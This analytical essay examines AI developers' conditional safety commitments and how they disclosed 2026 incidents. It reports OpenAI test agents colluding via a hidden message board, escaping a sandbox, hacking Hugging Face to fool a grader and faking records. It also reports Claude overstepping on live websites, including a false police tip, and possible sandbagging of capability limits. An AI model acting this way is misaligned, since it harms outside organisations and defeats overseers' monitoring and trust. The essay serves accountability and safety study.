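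Anthropic's main reason for such a clause is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The world could be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

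The accompanying explanation from Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons, and not all of them come from competition. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold. In biology, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. A company with no rivals would have the same trouble with testing, and it would also share Anthropic's problem that nobody yet knows how to secure a model against the most capable state hackers. However, it could respond to both problems by waiting, while a company under race pressure would risk falling behind its competitors if it waited.

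The old promise was also conditional. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and so created a serious risk. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In 2026 that exception became the norm, and Anthropic now makes a binding promise to delay only in certain circumstances.

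### The three scenarios in Appendix A

An appendix on competitors lists those circumstances. Two of its three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress or Anthropic expects it to.

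In the first scenario, Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The second scenario applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can.

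The third clause doesn't depend on a highly capable model. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay.

These scenarios leave out a close race in which at least one leading developer is careless, which is the situation the collective-action argument is about. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but does not commit to doing so. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

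OpenAI's provision binds it unless it can show that a rival is careless, while Anthropic has no binding duty to delay unless it can show that its rivals are careful or far behind. When rivals keep these facts hidden, OpenAI therefore remains bound and Anthropic has no binding duty to delay.

| Provision | Evidence that changes the rule | Result if rivals hide the facts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's adjustment clause | A rival lacks comparable safeguards | OpenAI must keep its safeguards |
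| Anthropic, first scenario | No rival is close behind | Anthropic has no duty to delay |
| Anthropic, second scenario | All close rivals have contained the risk | Anthropic has no duty to delay |
| Anthropic, third scenario | A rival has a better, affordable safeguard | Anthropic has no duty to match it |

OpenAI's arrangement is better designed on this one point, because the stricter rule stays in place when the company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Anthropic could reply that the rule isn't really strict if OpenAI can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

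### When marginal risk carries the decision

Anthropic can still justify going ahead on the ground that its own models add little to a danger that already exists. It has attached extra duties to that argument. They apply when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing. Its risk report must then cover four further matters:

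- how its models and safeguards, current and future, compare with those of relevant competitors, as far as it knows
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or building more capable ones
- what it did to raise public awareness of the risk and encourage suitable regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a risk report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

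Anthropic must do the additional analysis if it relies "partly" on marginal risk, but it needs the additional approval only if marginal risk plays a "major role." Telling the two apart takes some judgment, and the executives who would prefer to avoid a vote also oversee the drafting. Anthropic may also redact confidential business information from the published report, and a comparison with competitors could easily contain such information.

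Even so, these duties support candor in one important respect. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. In that case, a reader of the full analysis would learn that the company considers the situation dangerous and is continuing anyway. Without that promise, a company could report that its model "adds little risk" and let readers assume the model was safe.

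### What other developers have written

Google DeepMind included a clause that depends on competitors' actions a year before Anthropic's change. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presents some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. It adds that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. Anthropic makes much the same collective-action argument, but describes specific scenarios and attaches a commitment to each.

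Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, builds the comparison with competitors into the threshold. A model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. On a natural reading, a model that offers attackers only what a rival's model already offers doesn't uniquely enable anything. Such a model would fall below the threshold, and Meta would have no exception to invoke and nothing to announce, which makes this version the hardest for outsiders to monitor.

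xAI's framework of August 2025 relied more on fixed limits for its own models, such as answering fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions. A developer can check a limit like that without knowing anything about its rivals, and can't excuse a failure by pointing to theirs. The weakness is that a model can pass a narrow test and still be dangerous in ways the test doesn't cover.

### Does dropping the pause make honesty cheaper?

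A developer that must stop work when its model crosses a threshold has a strong reason not to find that the model has crossed it. In the earlier example, the developer lost 100 if it reported a result and 300 if others uncovered it, so it did better on average by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery was below one third. Suppose a rule now adds a pause that sets the developer back another 100 in either case. The losses rise to 200 and 400, and the developer does better on average by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below one half.

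Ambiguous tests make the temptation stronger, because the developer can resolve an honest doubt in its own favour without lying. By replacing the pause with a duty to publish, Anthropic may have made it easier to conclude that a threshold has been reached when the tests are ambiguous. The company has since acknowledged reaching its AI-research threshold, though nobody can know whether it would have acknowledged this under the old policy.

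Two cases are evidence against the idea that pause rules discourage developers from disclosing safety concerns. In May 2025, under the old policy, Anthropic activated its stricter biological safeguards even though it was unsure whether its models required them. OpenAI disclosed its doubts about Astra within a day, even though its framework required a halt for Critical models.

Neither case is very strong evidence. Anthropic found the 2025 safeguards manageable, so the rule had not yet required anything painful. OpenAI made its announcement shortly after another of its models had broken into an outside company's systems, when silence would have been especially risky. A claim of extraordinary hacking ability can also advertise a model. Still, both companies erred on the side of admitting a danger, which is the opposite of what the simple theory would predict.

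Clauses that depend on what competitors do also affect candor at the other developers, mostly for the worse. If developer A reports that its safeguard has failed, it gives OpenAI evidence that a rival lacks comparable protection. The same report could show Anthropic that not every competitor has contained the risk, which would free Anthropic from its promise in the second scenario. A's honesty could therefore loosen the rules for its rivals, which gives A another reason to keep quiet. Reporting a success has the reverse effect, because a developer that publishes a better and affordable safeguard obliges Anthropic to try to match it.

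One developer's use of such a clause can also trigger another's. If developer A lowers its safeguards because of a belief about developer B, B then has a reason to lower its own. OpenAI's requirement for public acknowledgment and supporting information partly guards against this, since B could at least check A's belief and correct it. If a developer can act on a private estimate of its rivals, a mistake could spread through the industry before anyone noticed.

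### The case for and against the clauses

OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks (Fortune, 2025). The strongest objection to both companies' provisions is that the public most needs a promise to be careful when competition makes care difficult, and both provisions let the promise give way then. Anthropic also dropped its promise before the situation it feared had arisen, so nobody saw how rivals or governments would have reacted to a leading developer that stopped.

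Competitors might have reacted better than Anthropic assumed. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants were more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had chosen it. A laboratory game is weak evidence about billion-dollar companies, but the collective-action argument also rests on a prediction, that competitors would carry on regardless. The nearest real example is OpenAI's partial pause in August. OpenAI said it caused great cost and delays, but the company was preparing Astra for release the following month. A company can evidently survive a pause of weeks, though Anthropic was worried about much longer ones.

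Defenders can point out that all of these policies were voluntary and open to revision. Anthropic's board can change its policy after consulting the trust, so the promise to pause always depended on the company's willingness to keep it. Anthropic considered defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected the idea because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. For anyone who wants to learn from these frameworks, it is better for a company to weaken a commitment openly than to keep a strict rule and quietly reinterpret it. The new policy also replaces the old promise with things outsiders can use, including regular risk reports and public goals that Anthropic grades itself against.

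Defenders of conditional rules are right that a rule nobody will follow does harm, because companies learn to slant their findings. But that is a reason for conditional rules only if outsiders can check the conditions, and at present each developer mostly judges for itself what its rivals are doing. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

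### A shared limit and the figures it would need

OpenAI moved towards collective rules in autumn 2026. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for developers to pace their progress together, with governments helping to monitor and coordinate. On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change over time.

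With an agreed limit, developers would not have to guess whether their rivals were being careful, but they would need a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A lower score means better prediction. Developers could publish this number without revealing how they built their models, but a fair comparison would require them to use the same text and allow for differences in how their models divide it up.

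Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last point holds if reinforcement learning can make a model much better at, say, hacking without making it better at predicting text, because a developer near the limit could then keep advancing without crossing it. OpenAI had paused this kind of training in August.

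Under a capability limit, a developer would want its model to look weaker than it is, unlike on most AI tests, where developers want a high score and outsiders worry about exaggeration. It could game the limit by reporting results from an older version or from one it had deliberately made worse at prediction. Checking for this would require access to the developer's strongest unreleased models, not just published figures.

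Kaplan's reply, which took four days, is nonetheless an instance of a rival sharing capability figures. It is an easy case, because Kaplan thinks the number is a poor measure of what matters, and a perplexity score doesn't reveal a safety failure. Rivals could also use better figures to judge how close the race is, and the models of competition discussed earlier differ on whether that makes them more or less careful. Under Anthropic's second scenario, openness would clearly help. If its competitors published convincing evidence that they had contained the risks of their most capable models, Anthropic would have to match them, and delay its own models until it did.

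## Two incidents of 2026 and how their developers disclosed them

In July 2026, OpenAI had to admit that its models had broken into another company's computers. In October, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unwanted actions on real websites, including sending the police a false tip about a murder. Failures like these are much harder for a developer to disclose to its rivals than a perplexity score. Outsiders eventually learned a good deal about both incidents, but each company had failed to notice or understand the problem for weeks or months.

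### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents, pursuing a task over many steps by running programs and using other tools. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to see their full ability, and relied on a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to keep them off the internet.

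*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had used an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face without being told to by a human. Many had been given impossible exercises and were looking for a way to fool the program they believed would grade them. The sandbox failed, and the agents reached some of Hugging Face's servers, login credentials and private code. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

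### Who knew what, and when

The fullest timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave each other messages and reach the internet | An internal team sees an agent doing both |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board |
| July 5 | Responders investigate an outage and find an intruder with administrator rights in an internal software store | Security leaders know about the intrusion but not about the message board |
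| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | The public, though not who was responsible |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish reports | The public learns that OpenAI missed early warnings |

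On June 27 the on-call staff understood much of what was happening and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know that the agents had a message board, or did not grasp what it meant, and they treated the incident as a security breach. The team took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to the store's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. By the next day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

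The May observation might have helped Hugging Face too. On May 26, agents in an unrelated research task used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and created material on its platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, and it is unclear from its report whether the team that noticed the message board also noticed these logins. But if OpenAI had investigated properly at the time, it could have found the logins and told Hugging Face about them more than six weeks before the break-in.

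OpenAI published two accounts on August 26 that differ slightly about the missed warnings. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, says they "should have".

OpenAI did not know during the break-in that its agents were responsible. It had automated monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Instead, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

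The agents also tried to falsify records. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. All of these were small experiments, and the agents' written reasoning showed that they wanted to deceive the automated grader, not people. Still, the agents were learning how to alter the records that developers depend on to report incidents.

### What OpenAI told the public in July

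OpenAI announced its role one day after making the connection, but by then it had little prospect of keeping the matter secret. When its staff contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about some stolen credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation. In the earlier hypothetical example, silence benefited the developer only if the chance of discovery was below one third. Here, discovery was close to certain, so OpenAI's speed is weak evidence of how it would treat a failure that nobody else could trace, whatever the law on incident reporting required.

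The first statement from OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as the attackers and outlined how they had escaped. It noted that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity. It did not mention the May observation, the June 27 alert or the July 5 incident. OpenAI has not published when its leaders learned of these earlier signs, so outsiders cannot tell whether it omitted them out of ignorance, caution during an investigation, or a wish to avoid embarrassment.

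The statement also called the incident unprecedented, referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". If Hutchins is right, competition encouraged this disclosure, because the break-in showed customers how capable the models were. The missed warnings had no such advertising value, so a developer in that position has a reason to disclose the break-in sooner than its own staff's role.

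Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were already demanding more detail. It also reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. In OpenAI's statement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had said he was grateful for the collaboration. Four days after that statement he was calling for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wanted OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study, and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for building defences.

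On July 28, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. It added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. This was accurate, but customers might also have wanted to know that on July 19, agents running on a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next commercial model, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI disclosed this in the August report and stressed that the model was distinct from Astra, had different later training and was not intended for release.

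The gap between the two accounts is the closest thing in the case to evidence of commercially convenient silence, but it falls well short of proof. The July update was about Hugging Face, the investigation was unfinished, and OpenAI published the fact while preparing to release Astra, when it was least convenient.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. OpenAI invited them back in early August to clear up questions about the data, and again in mid-August after they pointed out that the data were incomplete.

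The investigators had wide access in some respects. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, read more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and worked with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit it provided nearly 1,200, which it selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

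But the agreement kept them away from the question of who at OpenAI knew what. It covered seven questions about the agents, such as which models took part, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. These matters were out of scope:

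- the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, from May onwards
- the takeover of OpenAI's own systems after July 13
- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and how far the agents had compromised security
- how OpenAI investigated the incident, and whether its planned remedies would work.

The agreed period ran from June 26, when OpenAI said agents first gained administrator access, to July 13, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. Those dates were sensible for a study of the attack, but they excluded the May observation and the July 19 episode involving a system related to Astra. The June 27 alert and the July 5 incident fell within the period, but OpenAI's handling of them wasn't among the seven questions, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6.

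The account of the missed warnings therefore rests almost entirely on OpenAI's word. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI's report describes it as one of the experts retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way so they can claim legal privilege over the results. This suggests a concern about liability, which OpenAI would have had even without rivals.

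### Redactions, credits and the next invitation

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the terms. To protect themselves, the investigators stated on the first page that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text points out.

Most of the redactions that the text acknowledges were made "for IP", because OpenAI regarded the details as intellectual property. It withheld some quantities and some background on how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others.

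These gaps have the clearest link to competition of any in the OpenAI case, since rivals are the obvious people to keep such details from. OpenAI let the investigators see the unredacted transcripts, so its stated reason is believable. Withholding the details does modest harm to safety, because OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the habits behind the attack, such as probing for ways around restrictions, and other developers would benefit from knowing more about that training.

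METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to conduct the investigation. Many of the transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading. The investigators were therefore relying on a model that was made by the company under investigation and had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and worried that its summaries were too charitable. They didn't catch it lying, but they could not rule that out.

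A more serious limit on the investigators' independence is that METR depends on good relations with developers and wants to avoid giving them reasons not to share information. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions on the seven questions. They also corrected errors and changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

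METR deserves credit for the admission, which few auditors would volunteer, but readers can't tell which judgment calls were affected. The problem lies more in the arrangement than in the people. An evaluator with no right of access has to stay on good terms with the developer, which can refuse the next investigation. Race pressure makes this worse. If METR had published a harsh report on OpenAI while a less open rival published nothing, customers might have concluded that the rival was safer. METR's contact with OpenAI staff later figured in the company's dismissal of three safety researchers.

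In July, OpenAI said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers days earlier, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's August 26 summary added that the trick was pointless because OpenAI's version of the grader did not make the check the agents were trying to defeat. Since the agents mainly wanted information about the grader, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed their motive.

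### How open was OpenAI?

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, listed what was still missing in August. The 37-page technical report omitted the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, and the company did not respond to a question about it. The report also left out the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference on August 5. It was noticeably less technical than Hugging Face's July 29 account, which contained code and evidence from its systems.

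Other documents filled part of the gap. OpenAI's summary quoted several of the agents' messages. Wijk and colleagues described the instructions but did not print them in full. The agents were told to use one particular software flaw in each exercise and warned that any other approach would fail. Without this description, a reader might suspect that OpenAI had told the agents to win by any means.

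OpenAI has acknowledged that a team saw warning signs in May. The biggest omission in its disclosure is what the team did next, whom it told, and why the on-call staff in June thought the test could continue. Other developers could learn more from those answers than from the code, because nearly all of them will face the same problem of getting a researcher's strange observation to someone who can stop a test. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing this part of its response.

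The case for OpenAI's candor is still strong. Within weeks of a serious embarrassment, it gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them publish 91 pages of their own writing. It published charts showing that some kinds of cheating had become more common during training. It also admitted that its staff had missed warnings, which outsiders could not have discovered from Hugging Face's records. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an "excellent precedent". They may have had an interest in being invited again, but the data they received support the description.

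### Why the early warnings stayed inside OpenAI

Between late May and July 5, some people at OpenAI knew about the agents' behaviour, but the information did not reach those who could have acted on it. According to OpenAI, this happened because the behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident, and because recognising it required expertise from several teams. The company's remedies include clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

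Race pressure could have contributed. Staff who worry about delaying research may be more willing to let a test continue, and OpenAI did resume testing two days after finding the July 5 intrusion. The company also hadn't extended its costly monitoring to these tests. But no document or testimony has shown that anyone kept a test running or stayed silent because of a rival. A public laboratory with no competitors could easily have made the same mistake when faced with a kind of event nobody had seen before.

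After July 20, OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident but still withheld some information from the public. Legal caution, an unfinished investigation, or embarrassment could each explain the five-week wait for a full account. Only the details that OpenAI withheld as intellectual property clearly suggest a competitive motive, and they concern how it builds its models more than what went wrong.

### Anthropic searches its own records

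Nine days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations had noticed before Anthropic told them. The chance of discovery was apparently low, so the simple theory would have predicted that Anthropic would not disclose the incident.

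Anthropic may have spoken up anyway to protect its reputation for caution, or because the organisations it notified could have gone public themselves. OpenAI's announcement probably also made an admission less damaging, because customers could no longer assume that the problem was unique to one company. If so, one developer's candor can reduce the race pressure on the next, although a single sequence of events can't establish this.

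Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, explains that the company found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that an automated search had missed some other transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and they included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

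Anthropic didn't report the January incident for at least seven months because it didn't know about it. The company discovered the incident because it was preparing its records for outside reviewers. An outside review can therefore improve disclosure before the reviewers have read anything. OpenAI's narrower agreement with METR was less likely to have this benefit for May and June.

Anthropic also published a result unfavourable to itself. In the original tests, a set-up mistake had connected Claude to the real internet, although the instructions described a simulation. When Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, its model Claude Mythos 5 recognised a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic released the transcript for others to study.

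The same assessment presents the incidents as limited in severity. Each involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents or to hide what it had done. Coordination and concealment were two of the most alarming features of the OpenAI incident, and a customer comparing the two companies would notice the difference. Any investigator would ask about both, as METR's seven questions show, so the wording isn't good evidence of a competitive motive. But it shows how a developer can report its own failure truthfully and still look better than a rival.

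### The October report and the false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, dealt with milder behaviour. It is one of a planned series of separate reports, more frequent than the company's risk reports, and it gives examples of four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have done so
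- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using web-address shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching pages.

In most of these cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, notes that the detailed examples came from ordinary work such as web searches and filling in forms, not hacking tests. Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but also that users give models ambiguous tasks every day.

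Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a tip through its form as if it might know something about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them.

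Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip and two days before it published the report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the police's anger about the wait. But most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. That would put the discovery after September 18, less than three weeks before Anthropic notified the police.

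If that date is right, Anthropic still didn't know about the tip when it described its search of 481 million transcripts on September 9. The transcript may not have been among them, or the search may have missed it, since Anthropic was looking for break-ins and a web form is a much less obvious sign of trouble.

Anthropic did not name the organisations and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, because it did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems and they had asked not to be named. This explanation is credible, since Anthropic had notified every affected government agency and briefed the White House. Competition would also be a poor explanation for withholding the name of a police website from the public.

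The lack of names still made the disclosure less informative. "Submitting a sensitive form" accurately describes sending a false murder tip, but few readers would guess that this was what had happened. The public learned which website was involved because the Philadelphia police issued their own statement. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact", whereas the police wrote of real victims and grieving families. An affected organisation that is free to speak is a useful check on a developer's own estimate of the harm, though the police could speak only because Anthropic had told them about the incident.

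Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate. This makes tests less realistic and slows some of them down, so the company accepted a disadvantage that its rivals did not necessarily share. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company had already built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person. The same post discloses near misses in which Anthropic's models used several faults in its sandbox configuration but did not compromise any outside system.

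Nothing in the published record suggests that Anthropic kept the tip quiet because of a rival. Competition may have had an effect earlier, if haste is why the company let a model act on randomly chosen live websites without anyone checking what it submitted. Competition may also have encouraged disclosure later. In September, a few weeks before Anthropic's report, OpenAI had disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by AI models. Once one developer publishes such reports regularly, a rival that publishes none begins to look as though it is hiding something, and under the unraveling argument that suspicion should lead the rival to disclose too.

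## Unflattering test results: what was published and what was redacted

Unlike a break-in or a false police tip, a test result usually leaves no traces outside the company that would let someone else report it first. In 2026 Anthropic made several public statements about how much AI was speeding up its own research, and METR saw some of the private evidence behind them, so the statements can be compared with that evidence.

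The question matters for safety because AI that speeds up AI research could produce dangerous abilities faster than anyone can build safeguards. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, each generation of models largely creates the next.

### What counts as double speed

The relevant part of Anthropic's AI-research threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the normal rate. Anthropic gives the example of a developer that normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, which has the same effect as multiplying its computing power by nine. Two normal years would multiply this effective computing power by 81, so the developer has doubled its pace if it achieves that in one year.

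Doubling how much each researcher gets done is not enough. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still spend a week waiting for the same training run.

Anthropic also sets a demanding baseline. It compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. However, expecting a doubling is enough for the company to meet the threshold.

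### A reassuring report with thin evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR found that the report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had surveyed some of its staff about their use of the model, but the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More seriously, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

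METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a field of research.

The report also relied heavily on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey, none of which the public could examine. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, and that it did not assess whether leaving out the private evidence was appropriate. A developer can therefore withhold most of its evidence without redacting any text.

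The weak survey and the miscounted answer both look like ordinary carelessness, which can happen without competition, though the miscount did favour the reassuring conclusion. The review did at least prompt Anthropic to plan corrections. METR wrote a second review based on those planned changes and expected the company to revise the public report to match. METR (2026) had followed much the same procedure in March with an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

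Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analysed the model's sudden jump in ability and quoted Anthropic's explanation for it. The company said it had interviewed the people involved and was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were research-sensitive, so the public had to take the claim largely on trust.

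By summer, some figures pointed the other way. Anthropic reported that its contributors had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, doubling each researcher's output would not have met Anthropic's threshold.

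### Two versions of the August report

On August 14, Anthropic published its second risk report, covering February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. In the public version, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace, and it rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found Anthropic less confident in that rating, because models now scored too close to the maximum on its best tests of research tasks for the tests to measure further improvement.

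*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read a private version that was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the private text added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to an acceleration of 1.97, and thought the public would have learned more if Anthropic had described the result as about double.

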